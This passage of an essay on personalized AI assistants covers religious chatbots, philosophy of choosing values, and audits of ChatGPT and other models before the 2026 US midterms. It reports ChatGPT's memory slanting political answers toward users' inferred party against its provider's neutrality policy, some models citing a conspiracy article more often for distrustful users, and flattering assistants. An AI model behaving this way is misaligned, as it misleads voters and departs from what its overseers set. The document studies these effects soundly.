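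"Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," Sanders told Shiner (2026) in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, published in Crux, a Catholic news site that Longbeard has long sponsored. He was warning the Church about relying on systems it does not control, but the warning also applies to Longbeard. In the same article, Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's new AI commission, made a similar point when he called technologies "products marked by those who develop them". Sanders wants the commission to help create a test of how faithful AI models are to Church teaching, which would give the Church itself some authority over assistants that speak in its name.

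In the meantime, Catholics can choose between competing assistants. Catholic Standard's *As Church weighs AI's future, brothers behind Acutis AI urge Catholics* profiles two brothers who founded Acutis AI, a rival assistant. Even if these assistants are supposed to spare believers from choosing their values, believers may still have to decide which company describes those values best.

### The chatbot that was briefly a priest

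Catholic Answers, an American nonprofit that explains and defends the Catholic faith, released a chatbot called Father Justin on April 23, 2024. It appeared as a gray-bearded priest who called users "my child". Christian (2024), in *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha*, reports that an AI consultant who listened to the group's radio show proposed the chatbot. Staff worked on it for four or five months and tested it with questions from the show's callers.

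The priest character's replies indicated that it could absolve sins and preside at weddings. Catholics protested online, and by the next evening the character had lost its title and clerical clothes. In *Just “Justin” for Now*, Check (2024), the group's president, wrote that the priest was meant "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority" and that nobody had expected a user to seek absolution from a computer graphic. He added that thousands of people had already used the app. Many may have been testing it, as The Lamp's *Electric Priest* says its writer and most other visitors were.

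Critics got this assistant changed within two days, much faster than OpenAI's survey changed anything. They were not asking for a setting that would let each user decide whether Justin was ordained. In Catholic teaching, only a priest can absolve sins, so a user who configured the assistant to say the words of absolution might feel comforted but would not receive the sacrament they wanted. Some things people value exist only because a community has rules about them, and customizing an assistant cannot provide them.

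### Fatwa assistants in Indonesia and Egypt

Muslim institutions have begun to build their own assistants. *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* (Berita Harian, 2026) reports that Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's largest Muslim organizations, has launched ChatHPT for questions about worship, daily matters and fatwas (scholars' opinions on religious law). HPT is also the abbreviation for Muhammadiyah's collection of its own rulings, so the organization presumably chose the collection as the assistant's main source.

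In Egypt, the state's fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, announced a platform called Haseen in October 2026. Al-Shorouk's *بأكثر من 10 ملايين فتوى.. دار الإفتاء تطلق منصة «حصين» الإفتائية العالمية* (2026) reports that it contains more than 10 million fatwas. That figure doesn't measure use, and both services are too new for anyone to know how much people will rely on them.

Officials in both countries have limited what AI may decide. *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (Layli, 2026), a post on an Indonesian blog site, relays a religious affairs official's advice that anyone who needs a ruling should still go to scholars and religious institutions, because applying a text takes method, context and wisdom. On December 1, Al-Shorouk reported that the head of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs had said AI tools are not an approved religious authority. Egypt's two positions are compatible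 if Haseen only helps people find rulings that scholars have already made.

A Muslim who disagrees with one body of scholars can usually consult another. Indonesians, for instance, differ over *qunut*, a supplication in the dawn prayer. Nahdlatul Ulama, the country's other major Muslim organization, recommends it and Muhammadiyah does not. A woman who grew up reciting it would probably ignore ChatHPT on this point, but she would describe this as praying the way her people pray rather than as setting a preference.

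### Sandel and Taylor on choosing values

The political philosopher Michael Sandel thinks liberals cannot make sense of that remark. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), he argued that they imagine a self that stands apart from all its attachments and chooses among them, which he later called the "unencumbered self". Sandel thinks nobody is like this, because loyalty to a family, a people or a faith partly makes a person who she is. She comes to understand that loyalty much more by reflecting on who she is than by deciding what she wants.

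In *Democracy's Discontent* (1996), Sandel discusses a Connecticut law that gave employees the right not to work on their Sabbath. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1985, and one justice remarked that all employees would value the right to select their day off. Sandel answered that people who keep the Sabbath rest on the day their religion requires, not on a day they select. Designers who listed Sabbath observance on a settings page alongside reply length and emoji use would repeat the justice's mistake of treating a religious duty as a preference, even if they gave every user exactly what she asked for.

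The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991) that choosing something cannot by itself make it important. Nobody could simply decide that wiggling her toes in warm mud is the most significant thing in life. The act would need some further meaning, perhaps as part of a rite, and she could not invent all of that meaning alone.

Taylor also argued, in "Atomism" (1979), that people can choose how to live only because a society has given them language, schools, laws and a range of examples. He concluded that anyone who values the ability to choose has a duty to help sustain the kind of society that produces it. An assistant tailored to one person's taste draws on traditions that other people maintain. Even if all parishioners studied the faith alone with their own chatbots, somebody would still have to run the choir and teach the children.

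Unlike the republican criticism of providers, Sandel and Taylor's objection would still apply if a user ran her assistant at home, because it concerns what she thinks she is doing when she sets its values.

This is convincing as a description of religious life, but it is less clear that it gives a community any authority over a member's assistant. Sanders grew up Protestant and became Catholic as an adult. He may well feel that he discovered a truth rather than picked a product, but he might never have discovered it if his first church had controlled his reading.

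A user can also tell her assistant to follow her religious tradition. Lang, who poses the anchoring problem for advisers whose users change their values, thinks a personalized adviser can serve a devout follower while leaving room for small departures of conscience. A communitarian could object that this makes the Church's authority depend on an instruction the user can delete at any time. It does, but church membership in a free country is also voluntary, and most churches still guide the people who stay.

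### When a user's wishes have adapted to poor options

Other critics of individualism worry about the user herself. The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky argued in "Reconceiving Autonomy" (1989) that relationships with parents, teachers and friends enable people to govern themselves, rather than isolation. Her model was child-rearing, in which a child learns to make her own decisions because other people talk to her, give her small choices and take her answers seriously. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar gave this family of views its usual name in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection of essays by feminist philosophers.

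Relationships can also damage the capacity to choose. A woman whose husband mocks every decision she makes may stop trusting her judgment and then stop wanting to decide things at all. Philosophers use the term "adapted preference" for a wish that has shrunk to fit what is available. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which almost half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, while hardly any of the widows did. He concluded that the widows had learned to expect little, not that they were healthier.

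Leah, a hypothetical user, married at 18 into a strict religious family, and her husband handles all the money. She tells her assistant to help her stop minding. An assistant that always defers would write her a daily reflection on contentment. That would follow her wishes to the letter, but each reflection would make her a little less likely ever to ask whether she could have her own bank account, which a good friend would probably mention.

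Deference also deprives her of practice in defending her views to someone who disagrees, which is partly how people learn what they think. An assistant that never disagrees may take the place of someone who would. After the Google DeepMind trial, some participants were less comfortable asking other people for advice, which hints at this, but five days is too short to show much about what a year of such conversations would do.

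An assistant that always defends a creed has the opposite fault. Lang calls such advisers "static proselytizers", which answer every doubt by defending the doctrine, however much the user has changed. Nedelsky's good parent avoids both faults by telling the child what she believes without being alarmed when the child argues.

### Christman's reply

Relational autonomy can become a reason to ignore what people say they want. If Leah's wish does not count because her marriage produced it, someone else gets to decide what she really wants. The philosopher John Christman raised this objection in a 2004 article on relational autonomy and the social constitution of selves. He agreed that relationships form us, but he warned against defining autonomy so that only people in equal relationships can have it. Under such a definition, a nun who has vowed obedience would not count as autonomous, and others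 could discount her views about her own life.

Christman asks instead whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected on how she came to hold it. This resembles the test that distinguished a good teacher's influence from a chatbot's flattery. A nun who knows her order's history, including its faults, and still embraces her vow would easily pass. Leah might pass too, and an assistant should not assume that she would fail.

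An upbringing can shape how someone reflects as well as what she values. Christman therefore requires that the reflection itself be free of manipulation, but neither a provider nor its software can verify that from a few messages. In practice, Leah's assistant could tell her once that married women can open their own accounts, offer to explain how, and then help her with what she asked for, leaving the decision to her.

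### A student with two assistants

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that people choose among ways of life their culture has made meaningful to them, so liberal principles themselves give a reason to protect cultures. But he distinguished between a group's claim to protection from outsiders' decisions, which he thought liberals can often grant, and its claim to power to restrict its own members' basic liberties, which he thought they should refuse. He was writing mostly about national minorities and immigrants, but the distinction also applies well to religious assistants.

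Suppose Teresa attends a Catholic college that provides an assistant drawing on Church documents. On her phone she also uses an ordinary assistant that she has told to help her live as a Catholic and to point out where Catholics disagree. She hopes to become a deacon. The college's assistant tells her that the Church has closed the question of whether women can be deacons. Her own assistant says the debate continues and summarizes both sides.

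Her settings do not determine which of them is right. The Church's official teaching is a fact about an institution, and she has no more authority over it than Longbeard does. The facts supported her phone's answer, at least when the columnist was writing. If she asks whether to spend four years studying theology in the hope that the rules will change, she won't find the answer in any document. It depends on how much she would mind being disappointed, so her own assistant should follow her values on that question.

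The college can do a good deal for its tradition without touching her phone.

| What the college does | Protection from outsiders, or restriction of members? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to let a software supplier rewrite the assistant's theology | Protection | Yes |
| Objects when a company markets a rival as the official voice of the Church | Protection | Yes |
| Requires its assistant for theology coursework | A mild restriction, in a course she chose | Probably |
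| Blocks other assistants on students' own phones | Restriction | No |
| Passes her private questions about leaving the Church to the chaplain | Restriction | No |

Teresa's freedom to transfer matters, and the college might point to it, but that freedom is worth little if leaving requires too great a sacrifice. Kymlicka discusses a Canadian case in which a Hutterite colony, a religious community that holds its property in common, expelled members who had changed their religion. They had worked there all their lives and asked for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused them in 1970, so although nobody was keeping them in the colony, they left with nothing.

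Teresa's position is milder. If the college's assistant holds three years of her notes and prayers, it should let her take them with her. Her parents may stop paying her fees if she gives up the faith, and no rule about software will change that. But she should at least be able to get help thinking about leaving before anyone who could punish her finds out.

Sanders sees private assistants differently. He told Crux that banning AI tools only drives people to use accounts and agents "that no one in the Church can see or shape." He has a point about bans, but an account that no one in the Church can see may be the only place a student with doubts dares to raise them.

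### A chatbot with the right opinions

Some religious writers would not want Teresa to depend on either assistant. In *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, published by Christian Daily International, Dennis Petri, who directs an institute for religious freedom, says he turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot, although he shares some of its outlook. He also criticizes a chatbot from the Christian technology company Gloo that fits its spiritual answers to what the user already believes. "If I want something that agrees with me, I already own a mirror," he writes. He would rather have tools that help him find out when he is wrong, which he says used to be called education and discipleship.

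Petri's objection applies to a community's assistant as much as to a personal one. A believer who gets a correct answer in three seconds has not learned to tell it from an incorrect one. The experiments on flattery give Petri some indirect support, but their participants asked about quarrels, whereas someone who asks what a council taught in 1563 may just want the information.

Marc Barnes goes further in New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*. He grants that the chatbot's answers may be excellent, but objects that passing on the faith means bearing witness, so a person has to stand behind the words. When a chatbot replies that God is love, he writes, "no one is answering at all". He also notes that Catholics have made their own versions of newspapers, radio and television for generations while church attendance in the West declined, though he concedes that it might have declined faster without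 them.

Sanders (2025), in *In Defense of Catholic AI*, replies to another critic that giving up such tools would abandon people to relativist technologies. Chris Costello, who led the development of Father Justin, defended it as a way for people to sharpen their questions before taking them to a priest. These intentions are good, but by Barnes's argument even a successful chatbot would be a poor teacher of the faith. The companies could ask users whether they go on to see a priest.

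The answer will matter more for Longbeard's next product. According to Forbes, people began bringing personal moral questions to Magisterium AI within three weeks of its launch, and Sanders responded by starting work on Ephrem. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) describes Ephrem as a personalized spiritual companion, due in 2027. It is supposed to recommend prayers, readings and habits for each user, which Sanders calls putting a saint in your pocket. A reference library can be impersonal, but people who want a companion may want someone to talk to. Sanders, however, says he wants his software to be an "off ramp" that leads them away from their screens.

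## ChatGPT in the 2026 midterms and whether personalized AI erodes common ground

Catholics who ask Magisterium AI about blessings all get answers from the same library, but ChatGPT can draw on its memory of each user's earlier conversations. A Democrat and a Republican who asked it the same question before the 2026 American midterm elections could therefore have received different answers. If assistants did this on a large scale, voters might lose the shared facts they need to argue with one another. That loss would also affect people who never use AI, which challenges the premise that an assistant's behavior is mainly its user's own affair.

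### The Princeton audit

The most direct evidence comes from the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post by researchers at Princeton University. Between October 31 and November 3, just before the vote, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this with ChatGPT. Each participant then installed a browser extension that sent the researchers' questions to ChatGPT from the participant's own account. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, whom to vote for, and local news such as "What happened at Trump's Port Huron rally?"

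The extension sent ChatGPT each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary by chance, even when the memory setting stays the same. Suppose two answers about tariffs typically differ by 0.5 points on a scale of partisan slant when memory is off for both, and by 0.6 points when it is on for one of them. Memory then accounts for only the extra 0.1 points.

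Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans) without knowing which answers used memory. The gap in ratings between an answer with memory and one without was about 0.1 points (0.12 standard deviations) larger than the gap between two answers without memory.

Memory also moved answers toward the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If answers without memory follow the same bell curve for both parties, this shift would give a random Republican a more Republican answer than a random Democrat about 56% of the time, instead of 50%.

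The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage quoted by Tameez (2026) in Nieman Lab.

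Memory can shift an answer toward the user's party by adding a lean or by removing one, as two of the answers show. A Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy got a neutral answer, rated 0, without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. An Ohio Republican who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. The second shift only removed a lean toward the Democrats, so by the judges' standard memory made that answer fairer.

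An average shift of 0.1 points could come from every answer changing imperceptibly, or from one in thirty moving by three points, as the Michigan answer did. The second pattern would be more worrying for the few people affected.

The researchers warn that these preliminary numbers may change. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP, 2026) republished the post on November 18 with the same figures, while a fuller report was still in preparation. Researchers on a parallel project at MIT also told the New York Times that it was too early for definitive conclusions (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

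The audit may understate how much answers depend on who is asking. Even with memory off, a chatbot often has access to a user's name and rough location. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, but real users reveal a good deal about themselves through their wording. With or without memory, a Republican who asks why the tariffs are working will probably get a different answer from a Democrat who asks why they are failing.

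Voters faced factual errors as well as slant. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask. A wrong registration deadline could harm them more than a tenth of a point of slant.

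### Memory is not a political setting

None of the participants had asked for a partisan assistant. ChatGPT's memory is a form of inferred personalization, and users mostly do not decide what goes into it. CJR (2026), a journalism magazine, reports that the system created 96% of 2,050 entries in ChatGPT users' memories without a request from the user.

The audit is therefore better evidence about OpenAI than about user sovereignty. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes monitoring its models for bias to keep ChatGPT "politically neutral", and its Model Spec makes objectivity a default that only an explicit request should change. Under these policies, a user's history should not tilt ChatGPT's answers about tariffs, but in the audit it did slightly. Someone who believes users should set their assistants' values can object to this as strongly as anyone, because ChatGPT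 acted on a political preference that the user had not given as an instruction.

Deliberate customization might have larger effects. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, came closer to testing this by giving six OpenAI and Anthropic models a one- or two-sentence note about a user before asking them about the midterms. For each question, the models could search the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist publishers, three from right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar scored the first three sources in each answer from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning) and compared the answers with those given without a note.

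| The note about the user | Effect on the first three sources |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a particular publisher | That publisher appeared in 33 to 39 more answers out of 100 |
| Identifies as a Republican | Shifted right by about 0.12 |
| Identifies as a Democrat | No clear shift |
| Distrusts the mainstream media and has a theory about the election's integrity | Shifted right by about 0.12 |
| Is a college professor, or a real estate broker | No clear shift |

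A shift of 0.12 equals swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. The two occupations tested whether models would infer a user's politics from their job, since professors are among the most Democratic occupational groups in the United States and real estate brokers among the most Republican. The models did not seem to make this inference, or at least did not act on it. They responded most to a direct statement of what the user likes to read, which is the closest of these notes to a deliberate setting.

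The note about distrust made models cite the misleading article in about six more answers out of 100. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited it in 54% of answers with the note and 24% without. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 6% to 20%, though that rise could be due to chance, and the OpenAI models never cited it. A model can cite an article without endorsing it, and someone investigating a conspiracy theory may want to see it. But a single note made some models more likely to show false claims to people who had only asked about an election.

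### Shared facts as a public good

Common ground consists of the facts, questions and norms that members of a public know they share. Knowing that a bridge needs repairs is more useful when everyone at the town meeting knows that everyone else knows it, because they can then argue about who should pay.

Economists would call common ground a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and that it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Street lighting is the standard example. Public goods suffer from the free-rider problem, as does the households' bargain to keep trucks off their street.

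Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and an assistant that shares its user's politics is worth $20 a year to each of them. Each voter who switches to one becomes slightly harder to reason with, which costs every voter in town five cents a year. A voter who switches gains $20 and loses five cents, so she switches. If everyone does, each gains $20 but loses $50. Drivers choosing selfish car settings face a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure, except that here no single choice does anyone noticeable harm.

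The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about the internet in *Republic.com* (2001). He borrowed the phrase "Daily Me" from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT, who had predicted a newspaper containing only what its reader wanted. Sunstein thought such a newspaper would take away both the material people come across without choosing it in advance and the range of experiences most of them share, and that a democracy needs both. He also worried that people who talk mainly with those who agree with them become more extreme.

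Sunstein contrasted consumer sovereignty with what he called political sovereignty, in which citizens give one another reasons and decide together what they want. The two can lead to different results even for one person. Someone who mostly watches sitcoms may, without contradiction, vote to fund serious public broadcasting. Her viewing habits are then poor evidence of what kind of media she thinks her country should have. Similarly, her thumbs-up to an agreeable answer is poor evidence of what kind of assistant she wants voters to use.

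A defender of user sovereignty can reply that people don't owe it to their neighbors to read a balanced range of sources. Free countries do not fine people for reading only one newspaper, and a duty to consult a common source would give whoever ran that source enormous power. Common ground can also exclude people. In 1960, three television networks gave Americans plenty of shared topics to talk about, but gay Americans had little say in what the networks broadcast about them.

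These are good reasons not to force anyone to use a shared assistant. They do not refute the public-good argument, because governments often support public goods, such as libraries, without compelling people to use them. The argument's main weakness is the five-cent figure, which assumes that congenial assistants make their users harder to reason with. If they don't, the dilemma disappears, and nobody has measured this effect for AI.

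### What later research found about filter bubbles

The activist Eli Pariser gave Sunstein's worry its popular name in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), arguing that search engines and social networks were hiding opposing views. Researchers have since found much less of this than he feared. Hagar notes that audits of search engines found relatively little personalization. In 2023 Ronald Robertson and colleagues found that the news people chose to read was more partisan than the news Google showed them.

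Social media research suggests the same thing. In 2015 a team at Facebook reported that users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing news more than the site's ranking system did. During the 2020 election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, on an experiment with more than 23,000 users. They cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some users, and after three months detected no effect on those users' political attitudes. Three months may be too short to undo habits formed over years, but the experiment was large enough to detect a sizable change.

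So algorithms were less to blame than people first feared. This is a mixed result for user sovereignty. It makes the small effect in the Princeton audit easier to believe and gives less reason to worry about memory. But if people's own choices did more of the filtering than algorithms did, an assistant with a political setting would let them filter much more effectively.

An assistant also writes a single answer, while a search engine shows headlines from rival publishers, which the reader sees even if she ignores them. She can't tell what the assistant's answer leaves out unless she already knows.

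### Do people want an assistant that shares their politics?

The town in the example has a problem only if people want assistants that share their opinions. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 1,000 people in Britain. Each spent three to five minutes talking with GPT-5, which was instructed to argue for one side of a topic such as higher taxes on the rich or experiments on animals. Participants rated the assistant as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. The correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.3.

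However, participants changed their minds more after talking with an assistant that disagreed with them. Some of this may be an artifact, because people who give strong opinions on one questionnaire tend to give milder ones on the next, which would look as if the assistant had persuaded them. People who already agree with an assistant also have less to change. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that an agreeable assistant could still do harm by entrenching people's opinions.

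In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes a more hopeful finding from his work with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most.

The two findings are compatible. Eder and colleagues offered people an ally or an opponent but no neutral assistant, so their results do not show that people prefer agreement to balance. Hall suspects that people want neutrality when they think about it and agreement in the moment. If he is right, the gap OpenAI found with GPT-4o between what users click on and what they prefer on reflection also exists in politics. Assistants that people choose deliberately would then threaten common ground less than assistants a company builds by watching what users respond to.

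Studies of polarization mostly test assistants that disagree with their users, so they show what people might lose by using an agreeable assistant but don't measure its effects directly. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about issues such as voting by mail, most with a chatbot and the rest by writing an essay alone. When people defended their own position against a chatbot that took the other side, the gap between how they felt about those who shared their view and those who didn't shrank by about 0.3 standard deviations. It shrank less when they had to argue against their own position.

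It was uncertain whether talking with the chatbot had more benefit than writing an essay, and people who defended their own view against the chatbot showed slightly lower support for democratic norms than those who defended it in an essay. Zhu and colleagues caution against treating AI dialogue as a complete solution.

The party a chatbot appears to support also matters. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American participants talked with chatbots that posed as supporters of one party. Hostility fell when a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed with her, or when one from the other party agreed. Participants' own opinions barely changed. A Republican who hears a Democrat defend her view on oil drilling learns that Democrats are more varied than she thought. That knowledge is part of common ground, and she would not get it from an assistant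 that always sounded like a loyal Republican.

### One default for most of a billion people

Some critics fear the opposite, that everyone will get the same answer. Mill warned in *On Liberty* that public opinion was making people alike, and an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could do this faster than any newspaper. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an older post, applies this argument to politics, saying that a chatbot that tells millions of users that certain opinions are off limits could narrow what people regard as acceptable to say.

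If this happened, user sovereignty would be the remedy. Switching providers would help less, according to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), because models from different companies often give very similar answers. In its best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the replies fell into two main groups.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes that example and points out that it lacks a matched human comparison. This is a serious gap, because if researchers asked 1,250 people in the street for a metaphor about time, a great many would probably say it flies or flows like a river.

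Other evidence does compare models with people. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews studies that found models' writing more repetitive than human writing, and reports that most of them attribute the repetition to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used an early OpenAI model wrote texts that were more similar to one another.

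Similar wording does not necessarily mean similar thinking, though. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied entries to programming contests on Kaggle. As AI assistants spread, the contestants' code became more alike in its wording, but he found no sign that their approaches to the problems did. The result may not carry over to politics, because contestants have a prize to win and a score that shows whether an idea works, while someone asking an assistant what to think about immigration has neither.

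A society could suffer from fragmentation and uniformity at the same time, and the worst assistant for a democracy would cause both by giving everyone different facts and the same habits of thought. Citizens need to share facts and a sense of which questions are open, but they also need to disagree about the answers, or they would have nothing to discuss.

ChatGPT currently seems closer to uniformity, since a Democrat and a Republican who asked it the same question in November got answers with nearly the same slant. Differences between products may be larger. When the models in Hagar's experiment were given no note about the user, the first three sources leaned left by 0.10 with one model and 0.36 with another. That gap is about twice the effect of telling a model that its user is a Republican. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) found that models also used different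 sources for the Senate races. Grok favored the New York Times, while Claude relied on Wikipedia.

### Three ways to combine choice with common ground

One compromise is to give everyone the same facts but let users adjust the style, so one voter could get a blunt answer and another a gentle one. This doesn't cover emphasis, which accounted for most of the slant in the Princeton audit. An answer about tariffs can begin with higher prices or with new factory jobs, and every sentence in both versions can be true. A workable rule would have to specify which facts any answer must include, however they are arranged. Choosing those facts is feasible for a question about the date of an election but much harder for one about the effects of a trade policy.

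Labels on personalized answers are easier to require. Under Trump administration guidance, developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into models unless users prompt those judgments or can readily find out about them. ChatGPT could label an answer that drew on a user's history and offer a button to show the answer without that history. Users could then accept or reject what ChatGPT inferred about them, as user sovereignty requires. Labels would do less for common ground, because a voter who knows her answer is slanted still does not know what her neighbor was told.

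Hall's proposal goes further. He built a simple web app that gives everyone a neutral answer first, then offers answers to the same question from several declared points of view, such as a libertarian's. He also sketched versions in which a chatbot shows two perspectives side by side or asks users to pick one before they begin. The first design seems best because even users who go on to a slanted answer will have seen the neutral one, and they can assume their neighbors have too. People's tendency to stick with defaults helps preserve common ground here, although elsewhere it weakens the claim that users chose their assistant's values.

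Somebody still has to write the neutral answer, and mentioning both sides is not enough to make it neutral. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* makes this point in criticizing a Washington Post test. A model could mention both sides every time and still favor the left whenever a user asked it to choose. Hall suggests letting political groups write the partisan perspectives, so that conservatives do not get a liberal's caricature of conservatism. Those groups could also review the neutral answer before an election. They would not agree on all of it, but a list of the sentences they disputed would be useful to voters.

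Providers may dislike this arrangement because they could lose users to a rival that simply agreed with people. Hall admits that menus are annoying and that few users might bother with the extra perspectives. A rule for every provider would remove that disadvantage, but the case for it depends on how much harm personalization does.

### How large an effect would matter

A shift of 0.10 standard deviations in an answer doesn't shift anyone's opinions by the same amount, because people only half believe the answer and hear other things during the day. Since memory moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers in opposite directions, it may also have had little effect on who won. The concern is whether the two groups can still understand each other.

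How long the effect lasts probably matters more than its size in any one week. If the gap stays at a tenth of a point for ten years, most people will never notice it. The gap could also widen if a slightly slanted answer leads to a slightly slanted follow-up question, which goes into memory and tilts the next answer. The four-day audit could not detect a loop like this.

Researchers could look for a partisan gap by having the same participants ask ChatGPT the same questions every few months. If Democrats and Republicans began to get answers a full point apart on the seven-point scale, memory would be having something like the effect Sunstein feared. In a better test, researchers would randomly switch memory off for some users for a year, then ask everyone factual questions about the economy or crime and what they think supporters of the other party believe. Common ground would be shrinking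 if users who kept memory on disagreed more about the facts or misjudged the other side more. The same experiment could include a group who chose a political perspective for their assistant, which would finally test deliberate customization.

OpenAI could run this experiment far more easily than a university can. The Princeton team had to persuade 160 people to install a browser extension, and the effect they found is so small that researchers would need many more participants to tell whether it is growing. Regulators who want to know before the 2028 presidential election could require large providers to give independent researchers access to volunteers' accounts. That would be a much lighter burden than a rule about what the assistants may say.
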